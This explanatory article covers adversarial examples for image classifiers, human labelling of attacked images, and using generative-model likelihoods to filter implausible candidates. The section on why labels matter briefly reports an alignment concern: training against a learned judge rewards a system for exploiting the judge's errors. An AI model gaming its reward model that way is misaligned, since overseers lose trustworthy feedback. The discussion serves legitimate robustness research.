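# Using generative models to filter implausible adversarial examples

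## Adversarial examples, human labels and the place of a filter

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "golden retriever" or "7", to an image. Researchers test classifiers by searching for images that make them fail. Many of the images they find show nothing recognisable, and others no longer show their original subject, so people asked to label them waste time or give unreliable answers. One remedy is to score every image with a generative model fitted to images of each class, and send only the plausible ones to people.

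The method's search comes from work on adversarial robustness, and its reasons for asking people about some images and not others come from active learning. The closest working examples are in reward modelling, which trains a model to predict how people would rate a system's behaviour.

### Small changes and the label they keep

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, step by step, to lower a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct label. Zack M. Davis (2024), in an essay on adversarial examples for the forum LessWrong, explains how the same mathematics can be used to attack the classifier. With the parameters held fixed, an attacker can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, then alter the pixels to raise it. An alteration too small for a person to notice can completely change the classifier's answer. An *adversarial example* is an input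 chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong while people would label it correctly. The classifier under attack is the *target classifier*.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, puts such inputs into the training data. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

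Here *x* is a training image, *y* its label, θ the classifier's parameters and *L* the loss. The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, among changes no larger than the *perturbation budget* ε. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step in the direction that increases the loss and, if the result exceeds the budget, moves it back within the budget. The outer part then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image.

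The label *y* in that formula belongs to *x*. The procedure also applies it to *x* + δ, an image nobody has looked at, assuming that a slightly changed image keeps its label. This assumption is hardly controversial for a budget of 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, a common setting for photographs.

With larger budgets, an alteration can change the correct label. Davis describes this happening with a classifier that Madry's group trained adversarially on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier stays accurate until the budget reaches about 4 in Euclidean distance, but by then the search has started deleting part of the loop of a 9, which leaves a 4 or a 7. Training on that image with the label 9 would push the classifier away from the right answer. Distance alone is a poor guide to when this will happen, because the direction of the change also matters. Davis recounts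 experiments in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo changed what people saw in a photograph with alterations of Euclidean size 30. Two photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, typically differ by about 130. Random alterations of size 30 had no effect on people.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples using *f*(*x*), the classifier's label for an image *x*, and *o*(*x*), the label people would give it. A perturbation-based adversarial example lies within ε of a test image *x′* that the classifier labels correctly. People give both images the same label, but the classifier does not. An *unrestricted adversarial example* is any image, possibly an entirely new one, for which *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The function *o* is defined only for images that look legitimate to people.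 A *candidate*, meaning an image from the search that nobody has checked yet, can therefore go wrong in two ways. People may see a different class from the intended one, in which case the classifier's label may be correct. Or the image may fall outside the domain of *o*, in which case it has no correct label.

No formula can determine which of these has happened, so a person has to look. Song and colleagues sent each candidate to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority vote. Workers could press "N/A" if an image was not legitimate or fitted no class. The majority matched the official label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. Labelling is harder for digits that nobody wrote, a problem researchers encountered long before anyone spoke of adversarial examples.

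### Queries that people could not answer

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learning algorithm chooses which data someone will label. In the least restricted form, it may ask about any input, including one it has made up. Dana Angluin (1988) formalized this as the membership query, in which the algorithm supplies an element *x* and is told whether *x* belongs to the unknown set. Eric Baum then proposed a way to train neural networks with such queries in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991). Its abstract optimistically states that queries "appear to be available in practice for most problems of interest", for instance by asking a human expert.

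Baum and Lang describe the mechanism in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. A boundary inside the network crosses the straight line between a positive and a negative example. To locate it, the method asks for the label of the midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each question halves the uncertainty, so *b* questions locate the boundary to *b* bits of accuracy, and enough such points fix the weights of one hidden unit. The method worked very well when a computer function supplied the labels, reaching 99.7% accuracy on the parity of 200 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) in 30 minutes of computing time.

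*Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used* (1992) tested the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people labelling the images. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe what went wrong in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. A typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Averaging two images pixel by pixel superimposes them, and each further halving of the distance between them moves the query closer to the boundary between the classes. Angluin and colleagues cite studies in cognitive psychology which find that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where such a boundary lies. The algorithm was efficient because it concentrated its queries near the boundary, where its labellers were least reliable.

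Angluin and colleagues responded by allowing the answer "I don't know". In one version of their model, the finished classifier may give those inputs any label, since a person could not have identified them. The "N/A" button applies a similar idea in practice. It keeps guesses out of the labels, but somebody still has to look at each blurry image.

The other response was to choose among real inputs instead of constructing new ones. When Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) wrote about query learning, most of the work still had the algorithm construct its inputs. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, describe selection from a fixed pool of unlabelled data as one of the most widely studied forms of active learning. They still give the Baum and Lang problem as the main drawback of constructed queries, with a mixture of a number and a letter as their example.

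A pool is also limiting, since it contains only the inputs that someone happened to collect. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that this can greatly increase the number of labels needed. To find a straight line that separates two classes of points in the plane with an error of at most ε, an algorithm restricted to a pool needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. An algorithm that can invent its own questions needs only about ln(1/ε). Leaving constants aside, an error of one in a thousand takes a thousand labels with a pool and seven without. Inventing questions does not always help. If the positive class is an interval on a line, it may be so short that no method finds it faster than trying one place after another. These results also require every question to get a correct answer, which Baum and Lang could not get from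 people. A filter is an attempt to keep some of the freedom to invent questions while asking only those that people can answer.

### Generative models and the five steps

A *class-conditional generative model* is a model of what images of a given class look like. In symbols it represents *p*(*x*|*y*), the distribution of images *x* given the class *y*. Three families matter here:

- An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector of numbers and rebuilds the image from it, and the variational kind can also turn randomly drawn vectors into new images.
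- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator trained to tell those images from real ones.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

When such a model produces an image, it starts from a vector called the *latent code*. Some of these models can produce images, some can score them, and some can do both. The method needs a model to score images, and may also use one to produce them. The full method works as follows.

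1. **Search.** An algorithm looks for images on which the target classifier seems to fail. Each candidate has an *intended class*, taken from the original image or from the label given to the generator.
2. **Score.** A generative model of the intended class gives each candidate a *plausibility score*, an estimate of how believable it is as a member of that class.
3. **Select.** A rule, the *filter*, turns the scores into a decision about which candidates go to the labellers.
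4. **Label.** People say what each selected image shows, or that it shows nothing.
5. **Retrain or measure.** The labelled images go into the classifier's training data, or serve to estimate how often it fails.

Searching for adversarial examples and filtering them can be done in one step. The search in *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) has three competing goals: fooling the classifier, keeping the change small, and scoring well with a GAN's discriminator. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) also include a likelihood term in the search. They warn that the queries can be incomprehensible to the user if that term has no weight, and that the search stays away from the interesting cases if it has too much. The same trade-off applies to any filter, because many of the classifier's mistakes are probably on unusual images.

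### Plausible, recognisable, realistic

A plausibility score comes from a model, but people determine whether an image can be labelled and whether it looks genuine. An image is *recognisable* if most people assign it to the same class. It is *realistic* if people cannot tell it from unmodified images from the same source. The hypothetical images below show how an image can have one of these properties without another.

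| Image | Plausible to the model | Recognisable | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat grey square, scored as a lion by a model that favours smooth images | Yes | No | No |
| A black 7 on white, scored by a model fitted to white digits on black | No | Yes | No |
| A generated retriever with one ear melting into the grass | Yes | Yes | No |
| A genuine scrawl that half of people read as a 4 and half as a 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
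| A genuine photograph of a retriever in a diving mask | No | Yes | Yes |

Images must be recognisable for people to label them, but they need not be realistic. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, provide good evidence that people can label unrealistic images in practice. They searched for images on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. Earlier work had searched directly over pixels, which often produced unrecognisable images when both classifiers were robust. Reznik and colleagues instead searched over the inputs of a GAN. Their 1,008 images do not always look natural, yet people largely agreed on how to label them. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. The tested classifiers did no better than chance on the images made to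 expose their errors. However, participants had to choose between two labels, such as "lion" and "container ship", and could not answer "neither". They could mark an answer as a guess, but agreement on the better of two labels is weaker evidence of recognition than naming the object unprompted.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) uses 100 judges for each pairing of intended and target label to establish what the generated images show. A separate test measures whether people can tell the generated images from real ones.

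### Why the labels matter, and what they cost

Inputs far from the training data are a particular concern for alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A common plan is to train one model to judge whether behaviour is good, then use it to guide or train another. Davis objects that a judge that is almost always right on natural inputs is not safe as the target of an enormous search, because the search will find unnatural inputs on which the judge behaves differently. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this weakness may persist as systems grow more capable. The essay adds that when the judge provides the training feedback, training also rewards exploiting the judge's errors.

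Davis and Wei Dai disagree about how far adversarial training can help. Davis takes the result of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as a sign that robust training may eventually remove the errors, since attacks on their robust models also worked on people. Dai, commenting on Davis's essay, thinks such training only patches symptoms. Dai also raises a problem that remains whichever of them is right. Nobody can assume that an input far from any labelled example has the same label as its neighbour, and asking people to label it is slow and expensive. People may also misjudge some of these inputs.

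Human labels for adversarial training would be expensive, even though a single label costs very little. Reznik and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $250 for 64 participants. That works out to 25 cents for ten judgements of one image. Adversarial training makes a new altered image from every training image on every pass through the data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and three of the four classifiers in the study went through 300 passes. At the same rates, ten judgements of each altered image would cost nearly $100 million for a single classifier, and one judgement of each would cost about $10 million.

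Having people find the failures themselves does not avoid this problem. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) worked on a text classifier meant to catch descriptions of injuries. Most of the failures their contractors found involved indirect injuries, and even with a purpose-built tool, one of the researchers needed about an hour to find a missed passage in which a character unambiguously dies. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) addresses the same problem, the cost of human-made attacks, by generating synthetic ones that imitate them.

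No published study appears to run all five steps with real labellers. Song and colleagues searched, collected human labels and measured the result, but had no separate filter between the search and the labellers. Reznik and colleagues selected candidates by how sharply the two classifiers disagreed, not by plausibility. *High Cursive Complex Character Recognition using GAN External Classifier* (2025) uses a confidence score instead of a person's judgement to decide which GAN-perturbed characters enter the training set. Reddy and colleagues come closest in design, with a likelihood term, labels and retraining, but their labels came from simulated users.

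In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced those simulated users with paid contractors and studied a reward model for an agent that collects apples in a 3D world. The search ran inside a simulator learned from 160 hours of human play, and contractors spent another 10 hours rating the resulting video clips. In the version of the task with a cliff edge, the agent had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Rahtz and colleagues relied on the simulator to keep the clips intelligible and describe no separate plausibility score for filtering out bad ones.

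## How often an adversarial image stops showing its class

A filter is worth building only if a large share of candidates would otherwise waste the labellers' time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured that share for one strong classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

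### The images that fooled the best CIFAR-10 classifier

The classifier has 366 million parameters and was trained on real images and about 300 million synthetic ones. It labels 93.68% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Accuracy fell to 73.71%, which means the classifier got 2,629 images wrong, including about 632 that it gets wrong without an attack.

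Three people labelled all 2,629 attacked images, picking one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater. The people also labelled the original photographs. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%. On average, they still named the original class for about 64% of the attacked images, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

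With only ten classes to choose from, raters will sometimes guess correctly by luck. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Four raters guessing at random would meet the first condition for about 5% of images. Under the full rule, 1,902 images were valid. The other 727 were *invalid adversarial images*, which no longer showed their original class to people.

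About 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 284, were *deceptive*, meaning that the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had added features of another class. One photograph of a horse, for example, came to look like a dog. People can label deceptive images reliably, but their labels match the classifier's, so labeling these images doesn't reveal any classifier mistakes. The rest of the invalid images were *ambiguous*, with no object clearly visible, so people guess when labeling them.

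### A higher score for the same classifier

Robustness benchmarks compare the classifier's answer with the label of the original photograph. A horse that now looks like a dog therefore counts as a failure if the classifier answers "dog". Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test:

$$\frac{7371}{10000} = 73.71\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{7371}{10000-727} = \frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%$$

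The score rises by almost six points although the classifier is the same. The estimate for people rises too, from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both human figures rest on the untested assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the classifier got right. The images were also designed to fool a machine, so the figures do not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at people.

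In the same work, Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict a classifier's robustness from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the human estimate. They attribute this ceiling to invalid images. The match is suggestive, but it is between an extrapolated curve and three people's answers about one classifier's failures.

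The human study has clear weaknesses. All three raters belonged to the research team and knew they were looking at attacked images. The form had no "none of these" button. The raters also got more than a tenth of the unaltered photographs wrong, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to identify before the attack. The rule for passing an image is generous, though, because one confident correct answer is enough even if everyone else is wrong. Counting only images that a majority could identify would give a higher invalid share. The researchers acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the images into an online quiz so that others could add judgements.

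*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) contains a small sign of the same effect. Fort describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attacks had stayed within 8/255 and changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". The audience mostly agreed with the classifier's new answers, but this is weak evidence because there were only two images and people chose from a short list of classes. The note also documents a more mundane source of invalid images, a programming error. In other researchers' attack, each of up to 20 rounds started from the already altered image, so the changes reached 160/255 and hid the picture under noise.

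The revised benchmark has not replaced the original one. In April 2026, RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, still listed the 2024 classifier first, with its unrevised score of 73.71%. An add-on called MeanSparse had raised the same classifier's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but a stronger attack brought that down to 73.10%. For comparison, the classifier from Madry's original work on adversarial training scores 44.04%. Research also continues to use the original setup. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible.

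Adopting the revision would take continuing work, because the 727 images came from attacks on one classifier. Attacks on another classifier would produce different images, and people would have to check those too.

### Label changes that the classifier ignores

Bartoldson and colleagues examined only the classifier's failures. An attack can also change what an image shows without changing the classifier's answer, and the benchmark then records a success. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this case on MNIST. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. With *f* for the classifier's label and *o* for people's, an altered image *x\** qualifies if

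$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon,$$

provided that the classifier labelled *x* correctly and that people see some definite digit in *x\**.

An algorithm made these images by comparing a handwritten digit with examples of other digits, which it shifted and rotated slightly to find the closest match. It then altered the original to look more like that match. One of the researchers also made 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. They then tested several classifiers on images whose human label had changed.

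| Permitted change | Made by | Human label changed | Ordinary classifier agrees with people | Adversarially trained classifier agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Algorithm | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% | not given | not given |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Algorithm | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% | not given | not given |
| Few pixels, any amount (about 25 in successful cases) | Algorithm | 55% | 80% | 56% |

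The adversarially trained classifier in the table had learned to ignore changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, even when they turned one digit into another, so its labels never matched people's labels in the first row. Training with larger budgets made this worse. The algorithm started from only 100 digits for each type of attack, so the percentages are based on a small sample. The gap between 37% and 88% at a budget of 0.4 shows that the algorithm missed many label changes that a person could find.

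A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not protect against this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the algorithm's 100 images at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it concerns the original labels, not the labels people give the altered images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, which can be true even when the prediction is confidently wrong.

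The experiment shows how much room a budget leaves for changing an image's true class. Its rates do not transfer directly to CIFAR-10, because the MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 on the same 0-to-1 brightness scale. They also do not measure the share of invalid images among candidates, because a search that keeps only images that change the classifier's answer would discard every invariance-based example.

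A better measure of distance would not easily remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of another class is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. However, an imperfect filter can still save work if it is right often enough.

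### Why attacks on robust classifiers change what people see

Until recently, researchers usually treated a change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as invisible, as Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) do in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. In their examples, people's labels begin to change for some images at 16/255 and change in many cases at 32/255. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 16 points below the one that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. This difference probably matters, because how an attack changes an image depends on the classifier it targets.

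Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem, adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label *y* of +1 or −1, one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha y,\, 1) \;\text{ for } i = 2, \dots, d+1$$

The strong feature *x*₁ stands for what people look at, and agrees with the label about 90% of the time. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a slight lean α towards the label. An ordinary classifier can reach high accuracy by averaging the weak features. If there are 10,000 of them and α is 0.03, their average is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the lean, which makes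 the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1 and leaves *x*₁ unchanged, so a person notices nothing.

A robust classifier learns to ignore the weak features because an attacker can reverse them with small changes. It relies on *x*₁ instead, although this limits its accuracy to 90%. An attacker can then fool it only by pushing *x*₁ across zero, which also changes the answer of anyone else who relies on *x*₁. In real images, an attack on an ordinary classifier mostly adds patterns that mean nothing to people, while an attack on a robust one has to make the image begin to look like a different object.

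Whether an adversarial image stops showing its class within the budget depends partly on the original photograph. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast objects came to look like another class at fairly small budgets, whereas high-contrast objects stayed recognisable even at large ones. They judged this from sample images, not a labelling study.

Whether an image keeps showing its class also depends on how the attack searches. Attacks that follow the gradients of a robust classifier tend to change the class. Square, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that work, mostly preserves it but needs thousands of trials per image. Addepalli and colleagues found a way to preserve the class with less computation, by adding a penalty to the gradient attack. The penalty uses LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's internal responses to them. LPIPS could not separate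 images that kept their label from those that lost it when it used an ordinary network, but it separated them well when it used an adversarially trained one. Other filters built from a neural network's responses could have the same problem.

Addepalli and colleagues also measured how training on such images under their old labels affects accuracy. Standard adversarial training gave 81% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, but only 65% with a budget of 16/255. They then replaced the original label of strongly altered images with a blend of the classifier's own predictions for the clean image and for a more heavily attacked version. Alternating this with the LPIPS attack kept clean accuracy at 80% and improved robustness at both budgets over comparable methods. Because the new labels come from the classifier rather than a person, they can include the classifier's mistakes.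 Training at the usual budget of 8/255 may also produce some ambiguous images. Bartoldson and colleagues show one, made at that budget with the weaker attack used during training, that looks like something between a horse and a dog.

### More robust classifiers, more wasted labels

As a classifier improves, invalid images should make up a growing share of its remaining failures, because there are fewer failures overall and each successful attack is more likely to have changed the features that people use. If attacks always made 727 of the 10,000 test images invalid, those images would account for 13% of failures for a classifier with 44% robust accuracy, 28% at 74% and almost half at 85%. The real increase would probably be steeper, since attacks on weaker classifiers should produce fewer than 727 invalid images. This is a projection, as none of these studies counted invalid images across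 a series of improving classifiers.

Better classifiers still make genuine mistakes, though. Most of the 2,629 failures were valid images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust ImageNet classifiers that they had not used to generate their images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers evidently still rely partly on features that people do not use.

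Collecting three labels for each of the CIFAR-10 classifier's 2,629 failures would take 7,887 judgements. About 28% of these (2,181) would be for invalid images, with roughly 850 for deceptive images and 1,330 for ambiguous ones. A perfect filter could save at most that 28%, and a real one would also reject some valid images. At the 2.5 cents per judgement that Reznik and colleagues paid, labelling the invalid images would cost about $55. With a million failures and the same invalid share, it would cost about $21,000 out of $75,000.

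Bad labels may do more harm than the wasted money. If three people guess blindly among ten classes, at least two will agree more than a quarter of the time. Some 120 of the roughly 440 ambiguous images would therefore receive a majority label by chance, and the votes alone could not distinguish them from images that people had actually recognised.

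## Scoring an image with a class-conditional generative model

Some of the 727 invalid images in the CIFAR-10 study looked like another class, and the rest didn't look like anything in particular. A filter has to reject both kinds, but a score that detects one can easily miss the other.

### Four scores and two tests

Suppose a search alters an image *x* of class *y* and returns a candidate *x′*, which the target classifier labels *ŷ*. A model of *p*(*x*|*y*) can then supply four scores:

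- The class likelihood, log *p*(*x′*|*y*), measures how well the candidate fits its intended class.
- The drop, log *p*(*x*|*y*) − log *p*(*x′*|*y*), measures how much of that fit the alteration destroyed.
- The posterior, *p*(*y*|*x′*), is the probability that the candidate belongs to its intended class, given that it belongs to one of the known classes.
- The likelihood ratio, log *p*(*x′*|*y*) − log *p*(*x′*|*ŷ*), is positive if the candidate fits its intended class better than the class the target classifier chose.

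The posterior comes from Bayes' rule, where *p*(*k*) is the share of images that belong to class *k*:

$$p(y|x') = \frac{p(x'|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x'|k)\,p(k)}$$

A toy example shows how these scores can disagree. Each "image" is a single number. Classes A and B are equally common, and both follow normal distributions with variance 1, with A centred on 0 and B on 4. The log-likelihood of a point *x* under A is −0.92 − *x*²/2. The table gives the scores of three candidates whose intended class is A. Each started from an original at 1, and the target classifier labelled all three B.

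| Candidate | Log-likelihood under A | Drop from the original | Posterior for A | Log ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −2.54 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| 2.6 | −4.30 | 2.88 | 0.08 | −2.4 |
| −5 | −13.42 | 12.00 | almost exactly 1 | 28 |

The candidate at 1.8 is a believable example of class A. About 7% of class A lies even farther from the centre, and A still explains the candidate better than B does. For the candidate at 2.6, B is 11 times as likely as A. The candidate at −5 resembles neither class, and its density under A is about 270,000 times lower than at the centre. The posterior probability of A is still close to 1, because B is even farther away and the calculation assumes that every image belongs to one of the two classes.

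A filter therefore needs an absolute test, which compares the class likelihood with a fixed threshold, and a relative test, which compares the intended class with others. Suppose the absolute test accepts everything within 3 of A's centre and the relative test requires a positive ratio. The absolute test rejects only −5 and the relative test rejects only 2.6, so 1.8 is the only point that passes both. A stricter absolute test, which accepts only points within 2 of the centre, would also give the right answer for all three. But it would reject 4.6% of genuine A images, compared with 2.4% for the two tests together, because it also rejects points between 2 and 3 from the centre on the side away from B.

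The drop is a weaker test than it looks because it depends on where the original started. A move from 0 to 1.8 gives a drop of 1.62, and a move from 1.8 to 2.6 gives a similar drop of 1.76, but only the second move crosses into B. A candidate generated from scratch has no original, so its drop can't be calculated.

With two classes, the ratio and the posterior contain the same information. With more classes, the ratio can miss a problem. For example, a horse altered to be classified as a dog might look most like a deer. The posterior would show this, but computing it requires a likelihood for every class.

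In principle, the relative test should catch deceptive images and the absolute test should catch ambiguous ones. Both depend on accurate likelihoods, but generative models sometimes give high likelihoods to images that show nothing.

### Autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder proposes latent codes *z* for an image and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code. The exact likelihood of an image is an average over every code that could have produced it, which is too much to compute. The model therefore calculates a lower bound. The first step rewrites the likelihood as an average over the codes that the encoder *q* proposes:

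$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\right]$$

Moving the logarithm inside the average can only lower the result, because the logarithm is a concave function. This gives

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image accurately. The second term subtracts a penalty when the codes are unusual under *p*(*z*), the distribution from which the model draws codes to make new images. The bound can lie well below the true likelihood, and the gap can differ between classes, so the difference between two bounds only estimates the likelihood ratio and may be too high or too low.

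Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten autoencoders, one for each digit. They used the encoders only during training, because an encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool. To score a new image under a class, they tried 10,000 random codes, kept the best one and improved it with 20 steps of gradient descent. An image scores well under "7" only if the "7" decoder can produce something very similar. The ten scores are likelihood bounds, which give a posterior over the digits, and the classifier picks the most probable digit.

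Schott and colleagues attacked this classifier with many methods, including one designed for it. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each classifier, measured in three ways.

| Classifier | Euclidean distance | Largest change to a pixel | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Ten autoencoders | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
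| Ten autoencoders, pixels rounded to black or white | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

All four label about 99% of unaltered digits correctly, but when each pixel may change by up to 0.3, the version of the autoencoders without rounding gets only 8% right, against 88% for the adversarially trained network. The search over codes prevents attackers from calculating exact gradients, so stronger attacks may exist. Schott and colleagues judged that many of the images that fooled the autoencoders were near the border between two digits for people too, which is a more useful result for a filter. They also acknowledged that training a separate autoencoder for each class does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex images.

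Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used a cheaper estimate. Their "deep Bayes" classifier shares one model among all classes and draws only ten codes per class from the encoder, weighting each code by how likely the encoder was to propose it. They used the resulting likelihoods in three rules for rejecting attacked images:

1. Reject the image if log *p*(*x′*) is too low, meaning that it fits no class well.
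2. Reject it if log *p*(*x′*, *ŷ*) is too low, meaning that it fits the predicted class badly.
3. Reject it if the classifier's probabilities for the various classes differ too much from their usual pattern for the predicted class.

The thresholds came from the training images. For the first two rules, each threshold was the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In a toy problem with two classes shaped like crossing rings, these rules rejected points far from the rings. A version of the third rule also rejected points where the rings cross, which could belong to either class. The combination therefore includes an absolute test and a check for ambiguity.

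Li and colleagues set the thresholds to reject 5% of clean training images. On MNIST, the likelihood rules caught attacked digits once each pixel could change by 0.3 or more, when the damage was easy to see. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, the same rules missed attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, although people could see those changes too. The third rule caught over 95% of digits altered by an attack that stops as soon as two classes are almost tied.

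These rules are meant for a detector, which should reject every attacked image, whereas a filter should keep those that still show their intended class. Suppose a photograph of a cat is altered invisibly so that the target classifier labels it "dog". Li and colleagues' second rule should reject the image because it is very unlikely under the class "dog", but a filter should score it as a cat and keep it. Successful detection therefore shows that log *p*(*x′*|*ŷ*) is low, but not that log *p*(*x′*|*y*) has stayed high, and the likelihood ratio needs both. Used as a filter, a detector that reacts to faint noise would discard the most useful candidates.

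Autoencoders of this kind performed poorly on more varied photographs. Two versions of deep Bayes labelled fewer than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Li and colleagues suspected that comparing images pixel by pixel works badly for photographs. They then fitted the generative model to an ordinary classifier's internal responses instead of to pixels, which raised accuracy to about 90% and improved detection. Using these responses may also bring back the ordinary classifier's weaknesses, as the tests of LPIPS suggest.

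### Adversarial networks and trained class scores

A GAN has no likelihood to calculate, but its parts can supply substitutes. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a type of GAN whose generator receives a class label along with its random numbers. The discriminator has two outputs. The critic, *D*(*x*), estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. The auxiliary classifier, *p*<sub>D</sub>(*y*|*x*), estimates the probability of each class. Wang and colleagues combined them into one score:

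$$S_d = \log D(x') + \log p_D(\hat{y}\,|\,x')$$

The critic's test is absolute, while the auxiliary classifier's is relative to the other classes. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, so a very low value of either is enough to bring their sum below a threshold. The generator can be used to compute another score, the smallest squared difference between the candidate and any image it can produce for the class. Finding the closest image requires a search over latent codes, which takes about 300 steps for an MNIST digit.

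Wang and colleagues tested these scores on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. In the version shown here, the classifier also had to be at least 90% confident in that answer. They reported the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, which would be 10% for random guessing.

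| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and auxiliary classifier | 96% | 94% | 77% |
| Generator's reconstruction | 76% | 9% | not given |
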